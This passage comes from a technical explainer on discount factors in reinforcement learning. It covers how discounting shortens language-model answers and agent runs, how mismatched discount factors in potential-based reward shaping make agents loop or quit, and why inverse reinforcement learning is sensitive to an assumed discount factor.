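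They therefore looked for a good value by trial, lowering γ from 1 for as long as training accuracy held up. For each model and dataset, they reported the setting with the shortest answers among those that matched or beat undiscounted training accuracy. Qwen2.5 7B's answers to grade-school problems fell from 218 tokens to 170, while test accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, its answers fell from 491 tokens to 385 and its accuracy from 64.8% to 64.6%. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, cut its answers to problems from the AMC 2023 contest from 1,134 tokens to 716 while its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%, although that contest has only a few dozen problems. On a set of olympiad problems, Phi-4's answers became a third shorter and its accuracy dropped by 1.2 points.

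The accuracies are equal partly because of how Ayoub and colleagues selected γ. The experiment still shows how much text the models could cut before accuracy fell, and that the result carried over to problems outside the training set. The researchers also gave the discounted models more attempts per problem where necessary, so that both versions trained on comparable amounts of text.

Applying the discount to the whole response, rather than just the reasoning, lowered accuracy on the grade-school problems by half a point to a point. The model then sometimes left out formatting tags that the checker required, or dropped zeros from long numbers. In a separate sweep with Qwen3 1.7B, lower values of γ kept shortening the answers but could also make them less accurate.

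### When the task needs the turns

Ma and colleagues found large losses from discounting on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps where an agent carries out requests such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Executable tests check whether the agent has succeeded. During training, ProCredit reruns these tests after every turn and rewards the turn for any increase in the fraction that pass. A turn's credit also includes later progress and the final reward, both discounted by γ per turn.

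The experiments used Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, with three training runs per setting and at most 50 turns per attempt. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased the share of test tasks completed from 68.5% to 71.5% for the smallest model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for the middle one and from 65.1% to 78.7% for the largest. The smallest model's gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, but the larger models' gains are well beyond it. With GiGPO, another algorithm that uses the same progress rewards, the same change in γ added about 5 points for the middle model, about 17 for the largest and nothing for the smallest.

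Ma and colleagues then sorted the tasks by how often a GRPO-trained model had solved them:

| Model | Tasks | Turns at γ = 1 | Turns at γ = 0.95 | Success at γ = 1 | Success at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3% | 92.6% |
| 4B | Medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| 4B | Hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2% | 17.9% |
| 9B | Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| 9B | Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
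| 9B | Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Discounting shortened the agents' runs at every level of difficulty, but success rates fell mainly on medium and hard tasks. The 9B model's success rate on hard tasks fell by half. Ma and colleagues describe success on easy tasks as almost unchanged, which fits the 4B model better than the 9B model, whose success rate on those tasks fell by almost seven points. A γ of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of 20 turns, while the 9B model trained without discounting averaged 31 turns on hard tasks.

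The groups in which every attempt succeeds help explain the loss. With plain GRPO, the model learns nothing from such a group because all the scores are equal. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in more than 90% of these groups, so the model mainly learned from its successes to use fewer turns. When Ma and colleagues recomputed the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, the proportion fell to between 5% and 16%.

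They also tried discounting only the groups in which every attempt succeeded. This did no harm at 4B but lowered scores by more than 4 points at both 9B and 35B. It may partly explain why the damage grows with model size, since larger models fail less often and so should produce more such groups.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar loss of persistence within a single answer. Lowering γ for the correctness reward made the model switch approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that did not seem to lead straight to the answer. The experiments used a separate γ for each kind of reward. The correctness reward needed a high γ, while a low γ worked well for the repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens.

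### Why the results differ

Much of the effect of discounting depends on how many turns the agent can save. In *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, Ding, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to solve mathematics problems with code in at most three turns. Average accuracy on two benchmarks was 45.4% at γ = 0.5, 45.1% at γ = 0.7, 46.9% at γ = 0.9 and 46.2% at γ = 1. At γ = 0.5, the first of three turns gets a quarter of the final reward, the same share as the first turn of a 28-turn episode at γ = 0.95, but the three-turn agent can save at most two turns.

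Ding and colleagues conclude that a discount factor of 0.9 is best, but their evidence is weak. The scores they list for γ = 1 are identical to those of a run without their reward shaping, which suggests that the comparison changed both the discount factor and the shaping. In another comparison without the shaping, adding the discount lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

The usefulness of the lost steps matters more than their number. In the guessing game, a model that uses binary search doesn't need a seventh guess. In software repair, though, an agent often has to run its code, read the error and try again. Wang and Ammanabrolu varied the number of tool calls that a Qwen3-8B agent could make on programming tasks, together with the length of its context. After training, the success rate was 3% with ten calls and 22% with forty. A cap on calls is a cruder limit than a discount, but the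 result shows how much success on such tasks can depend on later turns.

The studies also apply γ in different ways. Ayoub and colleagues multiply the score of a whole answer by γ^K and choose γ to protect accuracy. Ma and colleagues compare only 0.95, the default in GiGPO, with 1. Ten extra turns would reduce the reward by about 5% at γ = 0.995, compared with 40% at 0.95, and the agent might have dropped its wasted turns and kept the useful ones. Their discounted version also combines two objectives, because it discounts the credit for each turn but compares whole attempts by undiscounted score. Their results are good evidence against 0.95 on tasks of this length, but don't show whether a milder discount would do harm.

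No single discount factor is likely to suit every task or user. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training one model with a range of discount rates and pairing each rate with an instruction, from "Work as quickly as possible" to "Take as much time as needed". The user could then choose the trade-off between speed and accuracy when giving the task.

### The end of the episode

Even at γ = 1, the training horizon ends with the episode. An AppWorld attempt lasts at most 50 turns, and nothing that happens in the simulated apps afterwards affects the reward. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 therefore extends the horizon from about 20 turns to at most 50.

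All these experiments measure success, turns or tokens within an episode. They show that γ affects how long a model keeps working on a problem, but none of them tests whether a model trained at γ = 1 has goals that extend beyond the episode. A model without such goals would also do better on hard tasks if it had learned to keep working until the request was complete.

γ = 1 can also be a mismatch in the other direction, when people give the finished agent less room than it had in training. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that the gains from such training come mainly from carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less from consistently better individual steps. As the number of allowed interactions falls, the trained model's advantage over the original model can shrink or even reverse. An agent that will have only a few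 turns in use may therefore do better if its training had a similar limit, or a γ below 1.

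## Shaping rewards built with the wrong discount factor

Designers add shaping rewards to speed up learning, but sometimes the agent learns to collect these rewards instead of doing the task. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard example, from 1998. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the same reward repeatedly.

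### Why potential-based shaping is harmless

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of shaping reward that rules this out. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), for example a guess at how close that state is to the goal. Moving from s to a next state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor of the training objective. They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, however bad the guesses in Φ are. They also proved a converse: for a designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics and rewards, no other form of extra reward is sure to be safe. Other forms can still be harmless under further assumptions, and Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, construct some that are.

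The proof is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Each potential enters once when the agent arrives in a state and once, with the opposite sign, when it leaves. Over three steps,

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). With γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the first term approaches zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices cannot affect its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

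### What remains when the factors differ

The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping reward equals the γ in the objective. If they differ, the shaping reward splits into two parts:

γ_shape Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ_train Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ_shape − γ_train)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is shaping that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The rest is an extra reward of (γ_shape − γ_train)·Φ(next state) on every step, and nothing cancels it. Its effect depends on the signs of γ_shape − γ_train and Φ.

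| | Φ positive | Φ negative |
|---|---|---|
| γ_shape above γ_train | The agent earns extra on every step, most in high-potential states | The agent loses something on every step, most in the states with the lowest potential |
| γ_shape below γ_train | The agent loses something on every step, most in high-potential states | The agent earns extra on every step, most in the states with the lowest potential |

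Potentials are often negative because a natural choice for Φ is minus the distance to the goal. When γ_shape is below γ_train, such a potential rewards the agent for staying far from the goal.

Suppose an agent stays forever in a state with potential Φ. The extra reward adds up to (γ_shape − γ_train)Φ/(1 − γ_train), which simplifies to

Φ · (1 − H_train/H_shape),

where H_train and H_shape are the effective horizons of the two discount factors. If the shaping horizon is twice the training horizon, staying forever earns half of Φ. At γ_shape = 1 it earns all of Φ, and it can never earn more. There is no such limit in the other direction. With γ_shape = 0.99 and γ_train = 0.999, the training horizon is ten times the shaping horizon and the total is −9Φ. An engineer who raises γ_train to make an agent more patient, and forgets the shaping reward, can therefore distort the task by many times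 the size of the potential.

### An agent that never finishes

Suppose an agent is in a state with potential 10. It can stay there and earn nothing, or finish the task for 5 points and move to an end state with potential 0. Without shaping, it should finish the task.

With γ_shape = γ_train = 0.99, each step of staying earns 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1, and staying forever is worth −10. Finishing earns 5 + 0 − 10 = −5. Shaping lowers both values by 10, so the agent still finishes.

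With γ_shape = 1, staying earns 10 − 10 = 0 on every step. Finishing is still worth −5, and discounting makes that loss smaller the longer the agent delays it, so the agent never finishes. A longer training horizon does not help, because the two values are 0 and −5 for any γ_train below 1. A much smaller mismatch can cause the same problem. With γ_train = 0.99, the two options are worth the same at γ_shape = 0.995, and above that value the agent stays.

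The opposite mismatch can make an agent give up. Let γ_shape be 0.95 and γ_train 0.99, and suppose the agent has to spend 20 steps in states with potential 10 before it can collect the 5 points. It can also quit immediately and get nothing. The points are worth 4.09 when discounted over 20 steps, but the mismatch lowers the agent's reward by 0.4 per step, or 7.28 in total after discounting, so the agent quits.

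It is easy to leave γ out of a shaping reward by mistake, because the correct formula can penalize progress. At γ = 0.99, a step that improves the potential from 10 to 10.05 earns about −0.05. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that any positive potential produces such a penalty when it improves by less than (1 − γ)/γ times its current value. A designer who sees this may well conclude that the γ is a bug. Without γ, every improvement earns a positive reward and standing still earns zero, and the agent in the example never finishes.

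### Adding a constant to the potential

A potential is meant to express which states are better than others, so it should not matter whether its scores run from 0 to 10 or from 100 to 110. It doesn't matter when the discount factors match, because adding a constant c to the potential of every state except the end state lowers the return of every finished episode by the same amount, c.

With mismatched factors, the same constant adds (γ_shape − γ_train)·c to the reward for every step on which the episode continues. The agent gains or loses this amount whatever it does. For example, if γ_shape = 0.991 and γ_train = 0.99, a potential of 10 gives the agent an extra 1 point for staying forever, which is too little to outweigh the 5 points for finishing. Adding 100 to the potential raises the extra reward to 11 points, so the agent never finishes, even though the designer still ranks the states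 the same way.

Such constants occur in practice. Müller and Kudenko recommend adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential, which shifts the reward on every ordinary step by b and can speed up learning. In a task that penalizes the agent 1 point per step, their rule gives b = 1 if the agent's initial value estimates are zero. At γ = 0.99, the constant is then −100. If someone later raises γ_train to 0.999 without changing the shaping, the mismatch adds 0.9 points to the agent's reward for each step it survives, which cancels nine tenths of the penalty meant to make it finish quickly.

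### Where an episode ends

Even when the discount factors match, the sum still includes γ^T Φ(s_T), the discounted potential of the last state. This term approaches zero in an endless task, but it remains in a task that ends, and the agent can influence it by choosing which state to end in.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. From a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for entering the first goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore picks the goal with no reward for every γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

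The remedy is to give potential 0 to whatever state an episode stops in. The shaping reward on the last step then subtracts all the potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this leaves the potential of the second-to-last state uncancelled, so the problem moves back one state. The zero-potential rule also covers time limits. A state in which an episode reaches its time limit has potential 0 in that episode, and can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

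However, the potential of the last state should stay if the algorithm treats a time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed, because that estimate already accounts for the potential.

A time limit changes the behavior of an agent that would otherwise never finish, but doesn't fix the underlying problem. If the potential drops to 0 when time runs out and the agent can see the clock, its best strategy is to wait until the last permitted step and then finish.

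These conditions matter most at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, where the leftover potential does not shrink at all. In *HarnessMDP* (2026), a study of software that controls language-model agents, the theorem takes its simplest form. With a fixed number of steps, no discounting and a final potential of 0, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the average potential of the starting state. (The experiments themselves used no shaping.)

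GRPO compares attempts within a group that all start in the same state, so correct shaping changes all their scores by the same amount and has no effect on training. A shaping reward can help in this setting only if it breaks the rule about final potentials.

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, deliberately break it. They train agents on long computing tasks and score progress after every turn, from 0 to 1, by how much of the work in the agent's files is correct. An attempt earns 1 point for passing the final check, plus 0.25 times its final progress. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time fails all eight attempts in a group 66% of the time, and without the progress term the model learns nothing from such a group. The progress term gives higher scores to failed attempts that got further.

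However, this changes the objective. A successful attempt always scores 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so every success outscores every failure. But training compares policies by their average score. A policy that passes 15% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.19, while a policy that always does 90% of the work and never passes averages 0.225. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences between policies can reverse in this way.

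### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a shaping reward that satisfies all its conditions can still ruin training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this with agents trained by PPO to cross a small grid. The grid had either a wall or a line of lava, with a single opening in it. The agent saw only a small square around itself, either 7 or 5 cells wide. Training and the potential-based shaping both used γ = 0.99, and the potential was 0 at the goal and in lava. They ran each condition ten times.

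The experiments compared two potentials, both equal to −1 at the start and rising towards 0 at the goal. One used the straight-line distance and the other the length of the shortest open path. On the lava task, the path potential clearly helped. With the wider view, final success averaged 93%, compared with 76% without shaping. The straight-line potential averaged 61%, but results varied too much between runs to show that it did harm.

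Both potentials led to more deaths early in training. With the wider view, 22.5% of the early episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line one. This happens because the rule for final states gives lava a potential of 0, while every ordinary state has a negative potential, so the agent gets a bonus for stepping into lava. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential adds about 0.5 to the reward for dying and at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole episode, the shaping adds up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal, but a nearly random agent has not yet learned this.

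On the wall task with the narrow view, all ten unshaped runs learned, but three of the ten runs with the path potential never did. Those agents looped until time ran out. In the failed runs, the undiscounted sum of rewards was higher for episodes that timed out (2.51 to 2.77) than for those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14). This is the residual reward from a mismatch with γ_train = 1. Shaping built for 0.99 balances only when the rewards are discounted at 0.99, so the undiscounted sum includes an extra 0.01 per step at the starting distance and more at greater distances from the goal.

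Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this possible explanation by adding 1 to the potential, which turned the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the residual cannot be the whole cause. They suspect, but did not test, that either the software's rescaling of rewards interferes or an agent with a narrow view cannot learn accurate values under shaping, because the potential depends on its position on the full map.

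Another experiment used a bonus that rewards the agent for moving closer to the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away. The agent didn't learn the task in any of the 20 runs with this bonus. Stepping back and forth between two cells is worth about 2 points under it, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

Other experiments also show that preserving the optimal policy doesn't ensure that an agent learns well. Müller and Kudenko gave a simple learner on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true optimal value of every state. It learned quickly when its value estimates started at 0.01, but had not settled after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Forbes and colleagues tested three methods that reward exploration without changing the optimal policy in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. None did better than the uncorrected exploration reward, which may change the optimal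 policy.

### Rewards written by language models

Engineers now often ask a language model to write the reward function. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models, mostly Claude Haiku 4.5, write reward functions for small grid tasks, then trained agents on them with PPO. They point out that the theorem does not cover these functions, because they "do not enforce the discount correction" and may include other terms, such as penalties for standing still.

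In a task where the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, average success rose from 2.3% without shaping to 58.3% with a shaping reward written in one attempt. In a task with a gap in a strip of lava, it fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. One of the functions for the key task gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. At the γ of 0.99 used in training, an endless stream of these rewards has a discounted total of 2 points, about twice what these grid tasks normally give for reaching the goal.

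The reward in that function was not a difference of potentials, so a missing γ was not its main fault. The theory does show how to repair a similar function. At γ = 0.99, a constant potential of −2 gives a reward of 0.02 on every step, but it also gives 2 points whenever the episode ends. With that final reward, the agent would gain nothing by delaying. Wang and colleagues instead gave the model training results and warnings about common faults and let it revise its code, and success on the key task reached 97.6%. They did not test whether adding the discount correction alone would have helped.

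It is safer to have the model rate states and let ordinary code apply the shaping formula. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that interprets images supplies only the potential. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026), a language model defines a measure of progress, and the training code combines it with the discount factor to compute a shaping reward. If the model rates states poorly, learning may slow down, but the optimal policy stays the same as long as the final potential is 0.

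### Is it enough to match the two factors?

For a single training run with a fixed γ, a one-line fix solves the problem of the changed optimum by making the shaping code read γ from the same setting as the training code. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states this requirement, along with a final potential of zero. The fix does not solve the learning difficulties that Khabibullaev and Dandekar found.

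Keeping shaping consistent with γ is harder when γ changes during training, as it did for OpenAI Five. Many algorithms learn from stored experience, and if the stored rewards already include shaping, they still reflect the old γ after it changes. Bahrpeyma discusses a similar problem with potentials that change over time. Updating only one of the two potentials in a stored step breaks the cancellation, but recomputing both with the current potential restores the standard form for that update. The same approach works for γ, but only if the engineers stored the states and kept the original reward separate from the shaping.

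Reusing a reward causes the same problem with fewer warning signs. A team that publishes a data set with only the total reward for each step fixes γ_shape for everyone who trains on it. Changing the time step can also create a mismatch. If engineers raise γ_train from 0.99 to 0.998 to suit the faster robot controller described earlier, but leave γ_shape at 0.99, the mismatch lowers the return from staying forever in a state with potential Φ by about 4Φ.

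Progress bonuses that nobody thinks of as shaping are the hardest cases to catch, because the code has no second γ to correct. Rewarding an agent for each improvement in some score is shaping with γ_shape = 1. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such bonuses add up to the total improvement only when they are not discounted.

The progress rewards that Ma and colleagues used on AppWorld have this form. They match the objective at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.95, where passing 60% of the tests immediately earns more progress reward than passing all of them 20 turns later (0.6 against 0.36, before scaling). The comparison between those two settings therefore changed both the horizon and how well the shaping matched the objective. These agents had no incentive to avoid finishing, because finishing did not take their progress reward away. The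 agent that never finishes has that incentive because the mismatch is combined with a drop in potential at the end.

Some bonuses cannot be written as differences of a potential, so no choice of γ_shape makes them safe. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, adds a reward of 0.1 for each successful tool call and subtracts 0.1 for each failed one, with γ = 0.99. Ten extra successful calls in a row add almost 1 to the discounted return, whether or not the user needed them.

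Matching the shaping discount factor to γ_train also doesn't fix a mismatch between γ_train and the discount factor used to judge the agent. Shaping then preserves the policy that is optimal at γ_train, including any short-sightedness. An agent trained at 0.9 prefers 1 point now to 5 points in 20 steps, and correct shaping doesn't change this.

Designers can fix even that with a deliberate mismatch, by setting γ_shape to γ_judge = 0.99 and using the optimal values at 0.99 as the potential. As Müller and Kudenko note, the best action in every state then earns 0 and every other action earns less. In the choice above, taking the single point earns −3.09 and each step of waiting earns 0, so an agent would wait at any γ_train, even 0. But the designers must already know the optimal values, which usually means having solved the task. If their values are wrong, they can no longer rely on the theorem,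 and an agent with a low γ_train will act on their mistakes.

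## Inferring a reward from behaviour with the wrong discount factor

Engineers who cannot write down a good reward sometimes use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain people's recorded behaviour. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is Google Maps. Its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

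### Solving for the reward

To infer a reward from behaviour, the learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator (the person or system it watches) chooses actions. Three models are common. In the first, the demonstrator always takes the best action. In the second, it is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that it usually takes good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, with worse mistakes being less frequent. In the third, it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. All three models contain a discount factor, and most algorithms treat it as known.

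A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor can mistake a person's impatience for a low valuation of a later reward. Take a person with γ = 0.9 who chooses 1 point now over 5 points in 20 steps. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that the later reward is worth less than about 1.22 points to the person, because at 0.99 the person would have waited for anything larger. A machine trained on that inferred reward at 0.99 will also take the single point, even though waiting is better under the true reward at that discount factor.

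If engineers only want a machine to copy a skilled driver, a wrong reward is acceptable as long as it produces the right driving. But the reward itself has to be right if they want to learn what a person values so that a machine can pursue it in new situations. Economists use similar methods to predict how people would respond to untried policies, such as a lower tax on new cars in Denmark.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

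Even with the correct γ and unlimited data, a learner cannot pin down a single reward. Potential-based shaping at the demonstrator's own γ changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it changes neither the best action nor how often a noisy demonstrator picks each one. For demonstrators who like to be unpredictable, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given policy π. Without its time index, it is

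r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γ·E[ν(s′)],

where ν can be any function of the state and E[ν(s′)] is its average over the possible next states. The last two terms are a shaping reward with potential Φ = −ν.

This ambiguity is harmless while everyone uses the demonstrator's γ. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping at that γ, by a positive scale factor, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

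At any other γ, the shaping leaves a residual reward proportional to Φ, as it does when designers build the shaping with the wrong discount factor. Designers choose Φ and can keep it small, but in inverse reinforcement learning every Φ fits the behaviour equally well, including one so large that the residual outweighs everything the demonstrator cares about.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with three states. An agent can go from the start to the end directly or through a middle state. Starting with any reward function, the paper adds γ₁x to the reward for the step into the middle state and subtracts x from the reward for the step out of it. With discount factor γ₁, the two changes cancel, because γ₁x − γ₁x = 0. With a different discount factor γ₂, they change the detour's value by (γ₁ − γ₂)x, where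 x can be any number.

Suppose the direct route pays 2 points and the detour pays 3 on entering the middle state. With γ₁ = 0.99 and x = −100, the two rewards compare as follows:

| | Entering the middle state | Leaving it | Direct route | Value of the detour at γ = 0.99 | Value of the detour at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Altered reward | −96 | 100 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

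A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with γ = 0.99 and a typical level of noise (β = 1 in the usual formula) takes the detour 73% of the time under either reward, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two rewards. An agent with the same noise and γ = 0.95 would take the detour 73% of the time under the true reward, but only 5% of the time under the altered one. The problem remains even when the discount factors are closer, since at γ₂ = 0.989, setting x to −2,000 again makes the direct route better.

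### How wrong the inferred reward can be

Skalse and Abate turn this example into a general theorem. Write f(R, γ) for the behaviour that a model predicts from reward R and discount factor γ. The learner sees f(R*, γ_person), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward R̂ that explains it at the discount factor it assumes:

f(R̂, γ_assumed) = f(R*, γ_person).

If γ_assumed and γ_person differ at all, no ε below 0.5 can guarantee that

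d(R̂, R*) ≤ ε,

where d is a distance between rewards that runs from 0 to 1, measured at any γ_judge. The theorem covers every behavioural model that shaping at the model's own γ leaves unchanged, which includes all three common ones. It also requires that the agent's actions affect what happens next in at least one state.

The distance measures how differently two rewards rank policies. The calculation removes shaping and the other differences that leave expected returns effectively unchanged, scales what remains of each reward to length 1, and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The scaling is needed because multiplying a reward by ten changes every number but no preference, while a tiny reward and its negative are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders.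 The most value someone could lose by optimising the wrong reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two fixed multiples of the distance.

Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly orthogonal, meaning unrelated, but their formula puts orthogonal rewards about 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5 is still a large error. It is the distance between any reward and one that makes all policies equally good, or between two rewards at an angle of 60 degrees, which agree to some extent.

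The figure of 0.5 comes from comparing two opposite rewards. Suppose γ_judge differs from γ_person, and let S be a reward that consists only of shaping at γ_person. A person with reward S and a person with reward −S behave identically, because at γ_person neither reward favours any policy over another. At γ_judge the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. The learner receives the same behaviour in both cases and returns the same reward, which must be at least 0.5 from either S or −S. If γ_judge equals γ_person, it must differ from γ_assumed, and then the learner's model predicts the same behaviour for some pair of opposite rewards.

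The problem is not limited to S, which is a strange reward to attribute to anyone because it leaves the person indifferent between all policies. Adding a large multiple of S to any reward produces the same behaviour as subtracting it, yet the two resulting rewards are almost opposite at γ_judge.

Inference is less sensitive to some other parameters. A learner can be completely wrong about how noisy a Boltzmann-rational person is and still recover the right ranking of policies. The discount factor is harder to get right, because published estimates of how people discount vary widely and the theorem applies even to small errors.

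### People who discount hyperbolically

People often seem to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. Their preferences between two plans can then reverse as time passes, and what they do depends on whether they foresee the reversal.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and enjoying the results one step later gives 30. Going home gives 0. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A naive agent does not foresee this change, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees it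 and goes straight home. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan and exercises.

Suppose a learner watches the naive agent and assumes that it discounts exponentially and acts optimally. Such an agent would not pay for a membership and then go home. If the learner also assumes that going home is worth nothing, it has to conclude that buying a membership costs nothing or is enjoyable in itself.

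A learner that knows k and knows that the agent is naive avoids this mistake, but it still cannot identify the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of a noisy naive or sophisticated agent determines the reward only up to a generalised form of shaping. If Q(s, a) is the value the agent assigns to action a in state s, then a reward that gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

produces the same behaviour for any Φ. So one number per state remains unknown, as with exponential discounting. There is no longer a simple formula for the altered reward, and someone who wants it has to work backwards from the end of the episode. (The results assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps. They don't give an exact description of the ambiguity for resolute agents.)

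The unknown numbers matter if the designer regards the reversals as mistakes and wants the machine to do what the person would have wanted without them. The designer might then keep the person's reward but replace the hyperbolic discounting with a steady γ. But in nearly every environment, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same hyperbolic behaviour but a different optimal policy at that γ. The only exception is a γ that gives the next step the same weight as the person does, which is 0.5 for k = 1. Even this γ fails in some environments where rewards can lie two or more steps away, because the hyperbolic weight two steps away is 1/3 and the exponential weight is 1/4. The machine would therefore need information beyond the person's behaviour to work out what the person wants.

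These theorems assume that the learner knows the person's discount function. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the error can be when the learner assumes the wrong one, as in the gym example.

### Limiting the possible rewards

The 0.5 result is a worst case over all rewards, so a single bad pair breaks the guarantee. Most of those rewards are implausible. For example, few people's preferences would match a reward that subtracts 96 points for entering a room and gives 100 for leaving it.

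Economists usually deal with the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of an outside option whose reward the analyst sets to zero. In the three-state example, fixing the reward for leaving the middle state at zero forces x to be zero and rules out the altered reward. It also makes a small error in γ much less dangerous, because the formula for all fitting rewards becomes a set of linear equations with one solution, which changes smoothly with γ. The inferred reward also changes smoothly in the simpler choice between 1 point now and a later reward. If a person with γ = 0.9 is indifferent between the two, a reward 20 steps away must be 8.2 points. A learner that assumes 0.901 infers 8.0, while one that assumes 0.99 infers 1.2.

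However, the analyst has to be right about the reference, and cannot detect a mistake from the behaviour. Suppose the true reward is −96 for entering the middle state and 100 for leaving it. A learner that fixes the reward for leaving at zero will explain the behaviour perfectly at γ = 0.99 but predict the wrong route at γ = 0.95.

Limiting the size of rewards helps when the two discount factors are close. If every reward in the three-state example must be between −10 and 10 points, x cannot go below −10, and the altered reward changes the best route only when γ₂ is below 0.89. This protection is weaker in long tasks, because a potential that rises by a few points per state can become very large without any single reward being large.

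A preference for simple rewards may help too. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* proposes assuming that the reward is sparse (zero almost everywhere) or has some other simple structure. The true reward in the table has two non-zero entries and the altered one has three, so a learner that prefers sparse rewards would pick the true one. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might avoid their result, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward. They also point out that a guarantee over a set of likely rewards would hold with high probability if the learner always chose from that set. Nobody has yet shown which realistic restrictions are enough.

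More varied data can narrow the set of possible rewards without assumptions about the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Cao and colleagues that does this by combining behaviour from several environments. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues with a range of psychological models of human behaviour. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The worst-case theorem does not rule out this kind of improvement in ordinary cases.

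### Better imitation with a lower γ

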